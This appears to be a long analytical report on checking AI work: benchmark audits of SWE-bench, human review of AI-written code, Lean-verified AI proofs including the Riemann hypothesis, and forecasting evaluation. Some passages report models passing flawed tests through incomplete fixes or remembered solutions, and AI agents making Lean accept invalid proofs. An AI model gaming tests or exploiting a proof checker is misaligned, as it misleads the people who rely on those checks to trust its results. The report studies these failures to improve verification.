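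OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%, while another 5.1% had other faults. About 82 tasks were therefore faulty, which is at least 16% of the 500-task benchmark, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

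OpenAI examined more tasks than Brand and Denain, had more people review each one, and found flaws in a higher share of them (59%, compared with 35%), although Brand and Denain had deliberately used a strict standard. One likely reason is that faults in tests are hard to spot, so extra reviewers keep finding more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Both audits probably missed most of the low-coverage tests, because they concentrated on tasks that models failed, and a test that accepts incomplete work lets models pass. METR's maintainers mostly read patches that had passed, so they were better placed to notice this fault.

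OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. For example, GPT-5.2 could reproduce an original fix from a short hint, and it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. An overly strict test may therefore reward a model for remembering the original fix.

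OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and based on their verdicts, 249 were broken, or 34.1%.

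The engineers and the agents differed most over low-coverage tests. Engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent pipeline did so in 4.1%. The true number of broken tasks could be higher than either total, since nobody closely reviewed the tasks that the first filter passed.

The best score is 80.3%, so even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the 30% that are broken. It could have done this by writing an incomplete fix that a low-coverage test accepts, by guessing a requirement that the description leaves out, or by remembering the original solution. The score does not separate these passes from real skill, so a rise above 80% would be hard to interpret.

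### How many bugs people catch

When a faulty program passes its tests, people have to find the fault without a warning. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. Thirty-six participants worked with an AI agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the researchers ensured that the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks would not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

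Reviewers found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, so the false acceptance rate was 61%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five. If one in ten programs that pass their tests has a hidden defect, reviewers with this error rate who accept all the good programs would reduce the share of faulty programs among accepted programs only from 10% to about 6%.

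Most of the participants were intermediate programmers rather than professional reviewers. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends on which defects the researchers chose.

Feedback may help. Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they saw how their earlier programs performed. They also did better immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed (12 of 24) than when a correct program came in between (1 of 11). These numbers are small, but they fit with interviews in which participants said that a visible mistake made them pay attention again.

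Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so looking for twice as long would not necessarily have caught the missed defects. In a separate study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Participants looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they were no more thorough. The researchers did not score how many faults participants found.

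Bugs from real projects are more realistic, but nobody knows how many remain undiscovered, so the share that reviewers catch is hard to calculate. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Developers had caught some in review and found others only after merging the change. The best AI reviewer pointed out 64.2% of the bugs found after merging. A careful reader could therefore have spotted many of these bugs before the merge, but any humans who reviewed the changes had missed them.

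The size of the problem for professional reviewers of AI-written code is still uncertain. The 61% figure comes from people checking for small planted defects, and most of them don't review code for a living. Professionals know more, but they review longer changes and have other work to do.

### Review load

AI models now write most of the code at leading labs. In January 2026 Fortune quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but the number of lines is close to the right measure of reviewers' workload. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading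 other people's changes in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take the whole working day.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described review as a bottleneck after output per engineer had tripled in a year. Customers told the company that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. Before Anthropic added AI reviewers, 16% of its own pull requests received substantive comments. Afterward, 54% did. A person still has to approve each change.

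Newman and colleagues ran their survey in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Those who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared the two periods:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
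| Authors unable to explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 40% | 26% |

These are impressions from one company, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Still, the answers suggest that more output leads to worse checking because changes are longer, authors know less about them, and reviewers feel pressed to hurry. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Using AI to help with reviews was not associated with less trouble keeping up, possibly because the people with the most to review were the most likely to use it.

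In one study of open-source projects, humans reviewed pull requests by AI agents about as often as those by people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, but many of those were in projects that may rarely review anything. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's got no review. Based on the paper's counts, at least one human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

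About a quarter of human reviewers' comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on human work. Reviews of AI code may also take more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

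### Which faults each check can find

Once good tests exist, it takes little effort to find out whether code runs, gives the right results on chosen inputs and keeps old features working. Speed is also easy to measure. Checking that the tests are good takes more effort. OpenAI needed five or six engineers per task to find the faults in benchmarks that other people had already checked, and a company would rarely put that much effort into the tests for an ordinary feature.

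Projects need expert reviewers to judge whether a change fits the design, contains unnecessary code or will confuse later readers, and to look for many of the security holes that automatic scanners miss. These judgements take time and knowledge of the particular project, and experts disagree about them, as METR's 68% figure shows. Expert review is therefore the hardest part of checking to expand, and it comes under the most pressure as AI models produce more code.

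People find some faults only when they use or change the software. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have affected how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. Developers may also not notice that code is hard to maintain until they have to change it.

When users report a bug, programmers can write a test that quickly checks for it in later code. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from fixes to reported problems. Such tests work well for bugs that return in a familiar form, but a new model may make mistakes that no user has reported yet.

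## Checking mathematics with referees and proof assistants

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a test suite tries a program only on chosen inputs. For most of the past century mathematicians have relied on referees, experts who read a proof before a journal publishes it. They can now also use a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 2026 AI models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in such a language, so some of their hardest work is also some of the most thoroughly checked.

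### Three questions about a proof

A reader of a proof can ask whether each step follows from the ones before, whether the theorem says what its author meant, and whether the result matters. A referee gets some answer to all three by reading the paper, but a proof assistant checks only whether the steps follow. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, point out that people who follow an argument line by line have to understand the objects in it, so they tend to notice if the statement makes no sense.

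Referees can't guarantee that every step of a long proof is correct. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls that a referee's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. But that result was so important that leading experts were reading the proof. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, was harder to check because it ran to 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computations. Hales meanwhile led a project to formalise the whole proof, which finished in 2014.

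In Lean, the proof assistant used for most of the 2026 results, a small program called the kernel makes the final check and either accepts or rejects the proof. Lean can also list every axiom the proof relies on. The usual definitions come from Mathlib, a library that experts write and review.

Fukui, a psychiatrist, learned how strict Lean is when his own proof failed. He had written a 60-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer rejected it without looking for the error, because such proofs nearly always contain one, and advised him to formalise it. Lean accepted many of the cases. For the general step, though, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had skipped. He had shown that a certain formula was not the square of another formula, but he needed to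 show that its value was never a square number. The formula t² + 1, for example, is not the square of any polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square number, when t = 0.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose somebody wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It is enough to show that twin primes exist beyond any whole number N, however large. Here are two attempts to write that down:

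- For every N there is a number p such that p > N *and* both p and p + 2 are prime.
- For every N there is a number p such that *if* p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

The version with "and" is correct. The version with "if" looks much the same, but anyone can prove it by choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Lean would accept this one-line proof, although it establishes nothing about primes.

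Most mathematicians would notice this in a one-line statement, but research theorems are often harder to read. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

Some mistakes in stating a theorem make it false, and so impossible to prove. Buzzard shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but does not exclude zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy instead makes a proof easier to find, so accidentally easy statements should accumulate among the problems that an AI prover solves. Wrong answer keys accumulated in Humanity's Last Exam in the same way, because the organisers kept only the questions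 that models failed.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis once contained a mistake that could have made it false. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition produced one that nobody had chosen. Fukui relates that Buzzard and another mathematician, Ellenberg, noticed that the hypothesis as written would be trivially false if this value happened to be zero. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1.

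Careful people make such mistakes too. Kallel and El Louadi cite a critic of the Kepler project who noticed that a constant in one of Hales's bounds could differ between arrangements of spheres, although the intended theorem needed the same constant for all of them. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives an example that didn't involve a computer, Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, under which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. Euler assumed the solids had no holes, but he had no definition that excluded solids with holes. The result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle on the right definition.

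Formal statements can contain errors even after people have reviewed them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements, which its team reviewed by hand before asking AI models to look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Volunteers have made 511 corrections of this sort to Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements.

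AI translates simpler problems into formal statements more accurately. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers checked 116 formal statements that language models had judged faithful to the original wording, and agreed on 111 of them (96%). The statements came from a benchmark, so the rate for research theorems is probably lower.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever settle whether a formal statement means what people intended. A program can compare the statement only with another formal version of the question, and then somebody has to ask whether that version is right. This rules out a proof that the statement is faithful, but a language model can still provide a useful check by reading the informal question and the formal statement side by side, as the models in the *Annals* audit did. The model can make mistakes, as an expert can, and researchers can measure its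 error rates as they would an expert's.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) recommends writing down the claim in the author's own words before checking begins, and letting an AI system change it only with a person's approval.

### Two OpenAI releases compared

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the answer to grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with far more pairs. The same day, five mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified and explained which older ideas it used. They had presumably seen the proof before the announcement, so we can't infer from the dates how long the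 checking took.

Ten more results followed on 1 August, this time with Lean proofs that contained no unproved steps. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so a person who trusted Lean had to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the code. But the statements included 218 purpose-built definitions, even though Mathlib was available. One statement about codes on spheres used 60 of them. A reader has to check whether each definition matches what mathematicians normally mean by the term. OpenAI's records listed the work as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert had checked the definitions.

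One of the ten results refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, the conjecture that two infinite groups of a certain kind must be essentially the same if the algebras built from them are the same. Within a day, a critic argued that OpenAI's groups did not meet one of the conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI replied, others found an apparent error in the critique, and some suspected that an AI model had written the critique. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a qualified specialist had read and publicly explained the 223 lines of Lean that state the theorem. They estimate that reading those lines would take an afternoon but judging them would take days, and that few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to judge them.

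Lean could have settled more of this than they acknowledge. They say the formal statement contains the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. Since Lean checked that OpenAI's groups satisfy that condition, the critic must have been wrong on that point. Someone still had to compare the other definitions, such as those of the algebras, with the usual ones.

By September the refutation of the conjecture no longer depended on this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that a researcher named Zhou, with help from an OpenAI model, had published a separate counterexample. Zhou's counterexample is a single pair of groups and OpenAI's theorem provides an infinite family, but one pair is enough to refute the conjecture.

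Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed serious error in any main theorem. The assessments varied in depth, and the reviewers' qualifications are often unclear. One reviewer thought that parts of the argument for a result on the volumes of convex shapes were too compressed to verify. Lean had accepted that proof, so the complaint concerns the version written for people. Another reviewer reported an apparent serious mistake, then withdrew the report after finding that software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting text from a PDF, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success.

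Kallel and El Louadi conclude from the two releases that computers can reduce the amount of reading but can't supply the expert to do it. They recommend using library definitions wherever these exist, and having a named, credited and preferably paid person approve each formal statement. The advice is sensible, but they base it on two cases from one company, and the Connes result might have been hard to check in any format because so few people work on the subject.

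### The October 2026 release

OpenAI's next release was far larger. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If every result holds, the success rate was about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

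OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of 719 manuscripts (42%) had their main results formalised in Lean. The three withdrawn manuscripts were not among the 300.

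Of the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs, three were withdrawn, which is under 1%. But this is only the share in which somebody quickly found a fatal error, and nobody knows how many people had read the rest.

A paper's Lean code doesn't always prove its main theorem. On Xena, Buzzard counts about 38 of 290 theorems whose code does not state the paper's main result, and he notes that OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. If the code states the paper's theorem correctly and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, and no referee needs to recheck the steps.

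Buzzard wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet tested many of the Lean files systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. There seems to be no public count of how many of the 372 results outside mathematicians have checked, or of the hours they spent. DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians have needed days just to work out whether the model understood a question. At three days per result, one specialist would need 1,116 working days, or about five years, to check the whole collection. A hundred specialists could finish in a little over two weeks, if each result went to someone who knew the subject. The total work is therefore manageable, but it is hard to find the right person for each problem and give that person a reason to do it.

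One of the most important October results has had an unusually strong check. OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function and a family of related functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, and that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check. Six weeks later, a different proof established a stronger theorem that implies this one.

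### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

That stronger theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, together with its extension to the related functions. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean, but no readable version of the argument, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Reading the code at five seconds a line would take about 24,000 hours.

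Nobody had to read it to find out whether the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, using four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

| What needs checking | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
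| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

The Riemann hypothesis is proved. The table also shows why the Connes dispute did not recur. Loeffler and Stoll's project had settled the wording of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, and Alpöge supplied no private definitions for others to judge.

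Checking the proof by computer took little time. Sutherland (2026) logged each check on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On large machines, one independent checker went through the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the faster check. Hardware can still be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

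Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers using similar formulas. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. The new proofs show that no similarly fast method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both proofs come with Lean versions, so VP ≠ VNP is also proved. People still have to confirm that the definitions are the usual ones, which should take far less reading than the proofs. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called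 the result the year's most important in his field so far.

### An attack that was quick to confirm

Some results need no proof assistant because they are hard to find but easy for the right experts to recognise. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient confirm who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

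The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. If breaking a key had taken 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, it would now take 2⁶⁴, 18 quintillion times fewer. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published. Even if they had advance notice, they needed far less time to confirm the attack than reviewers had spent failing to find one. As with a reported bug, the designers had only one argument to follow, and it concerned a scheme they knew better than anyone.

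The asymmetry of verification is most useful here, but refutations are not always so quick to check. OpenAI's answer to the Connes conjecture was also a counterexample, and it involved infinite objects that few people understand. Only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, teaching it and using it, and that computer-checked proofs could not replace this process. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026, with OpenAI's October release as their main example. They warn that formal statements may be wrong, and they also ask who checks the checker. During the summer of 2026, AI agents found ways to make Lean accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a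 famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. An independent checker called nanoda missed the errors too. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a single false result could slip into a shared library and let anyone "prove" anything.

This was a fair warning in the summer, and nanoda's failure shows that separately written checkers can miss the same error. The people who verified the Riemann hypothesis took it into account. Two of the programs they used have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be incapable of accepting a false proof. They also ran their checks on an exported copy with no active code, in case the original did something malicious. Buzzard shares some of the worry about libraries. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would more likely than not do lasting damage.

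DeMillo and Lipton's main objection would apply even if every checker were perfect. In their view, a proof is valuable because people use its ideas elsewhere. They argue that a verified proof nobody can read conveys one bit of information and does not function as a proof at all. They challenge AI companies to bring one good result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience.

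One answer is that people already rely on things they don't understand. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that nobody can say what chess insight a neural network uses to beat a grandmaster, yet people accept that the program works. But people don't use chess programs to find out whether theorems are true, and DeMillo and Lipton could reply that mathematics has a different purpose from winning games.

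A better answer is to separate truth from understanding. Before November, mathematicians had proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". These now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands Alpöge's proof. DeMillo and Lipton respond that nobody goes through the literature removing the "if" clauses, and that such theorems were interesting anyway. The ideas in them were interesting, but anyone who wants to use the conclusions needs to know that the hypothesis is true. Fukui adds that once a theorem has been checked, mathematicians can ask why the argument works without first wondering whether it does.

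The strongest reply is that mathematicians have begun to learn from the machine proofs. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, within weeks of OpenAI's August release mathematicians had used the method behind one result, about a long-sought kind of infinite group, to construct new examples. This is a clear counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's claim that AI output contains no ideas for others to take. Five days after Alpöge's release, a team that included Anthropic staff and Claude had cut the Riemann proof to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had written a 265-page guide, though it assumed 13 of the key facts without proof. Three other mathematicians had proposed a public project to produce a complete proof that people can read.

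Contrary to DeMillo and Lipton, people can know the theorem is true before anyone has read such a proof, but they are right that readers are scarce. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem holds and knowing why an "understanding debt", and points out that mathematicians get little credit for explaining someone else's proof. People will do it anyway for the Riemann hypothesis, but the more obscure of the 372 October results may wait much longer.

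## Checking forecasts against events

People can check a proof as soon as it is written, but they can check a forecast only after the event happens or fails to happen. The check is then nearly perfect. Even someone who knows nothing about politics can look up who won an election. Still, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) notes that Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly, and that one team using an AI search tool to settle questions had an error rate of 1 to 5%. That rate is well below the share of wrong answers that audits found in Humanity's Last Exam.

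Researchers can learn little about a forecast from one outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been right, because three in ten such events shouldn't happen. Researchers can only judge a forecaster over many questions, and they have to wait for the answers.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares the difference between the outcome and the forecast:

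Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose that each event in a long series has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 80%:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
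|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The second forecaster is off by ten percentage points on every question, but their average score is only 0.01 worse. The second forecaster has a 70% chance of getting the better score on any single question, because the higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens.

Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. If an event has a 5% chance, a forecaster who says 5% can expect a score of 0.0475, which looks far better than 0.21 but takes no more skill. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the others, averages about 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, averages about 0.1 and appears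 to be the better forecaster.

### How many questions it takes

In the table above, the more accurate forecaster loses by 0.05 when the event happens and wins by 0.15 when it doesn't. The average difference is 0.01, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09, or roughly 0.1. After n questions the 95% margin of error on the average is 1.96 × 0.1/√n. For that margin to shrink to the size of the true difference,

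n = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384.

After 50 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about 24% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites the same figure for a 50-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and a noisier one. A study with 384 questions has only a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 785 questions.

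Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models is better at predicting events ten years away. If the researcher asks both models 384 questions today, the result will arrive at the end of 2036, when probably nobody will still be using either model. Asking more questions would make the result more precise, but it would not arrive any sooner. The researcher could test both models on questions that resolve within weeks, but would have to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

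The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten-year questions often aren't, because one war or a change in the speed of AI progress can affect hundreds of them. If the differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of just 0.01, the margin of error stays above about 0.02 however many questions the researcher asks. A true difference of 0.01 would then be too small to detect.

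Forecasters can also gain by gambling when questions are correlated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025. A careful forecaster would average over both possible results of the presidential election. A forecaster who treats one result as certain has roughly an even chance of beating every careful rival, so when many models compete, the winner may be one that gambled and was lucky.

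### Models against human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others follow templates based on databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. According to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.096 in 2024, and the general public scored 0.121. The best model scored 0.122 if it could see the crowd's forecasts and 0.136 if it couldn't.

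The models then caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still 0.017 points ahead earlier in 2026, a gap equal to about a year of model progress, and the institute expected models to match them in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems already had. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and it was the first system to rank above them on market questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, though values that low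 are also common when a model is slightly worse. Since superforecasters were well ahead of the public in 2024, the best systems presumably are too.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, has objected to the comparison. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 and that the models answered entirely different questions. The benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment adds uncertainty. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one of them will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly require looking up data. These objections are reasonable, although the company has an obvious interest in the result. The institute also warns that the comparison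 with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a tournament that avoids the main problems. Ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, and Metaculus chooses the bot team by its results on other questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores so far:

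| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score is based on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave it about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be a little behind or a little ahead. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

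Bots have also done well in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

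The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) agrees and asks how far this success extends to less ordinary questions, such as how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Outcomes are a weaker check on conditional forecasts like that one, because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won.

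### Leaked answers in past questions

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved and try to withhold everything people learned after a chosen date. This is called backtesting, and the answers can still leak to the model in several ways.

The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher could include it in a 2025 test because the answer was already known to be no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed by 2025. A model could therefore infer the answer from the date of the test, without any information about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

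Other researchers write questions from old news reports. News covers things that happened far more than things that didn't, and the resulting questions can be strangely specific. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have had reason to ask that without knowing about the body, so a forecaster could guess from the question that the answer was yes. Even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set right.

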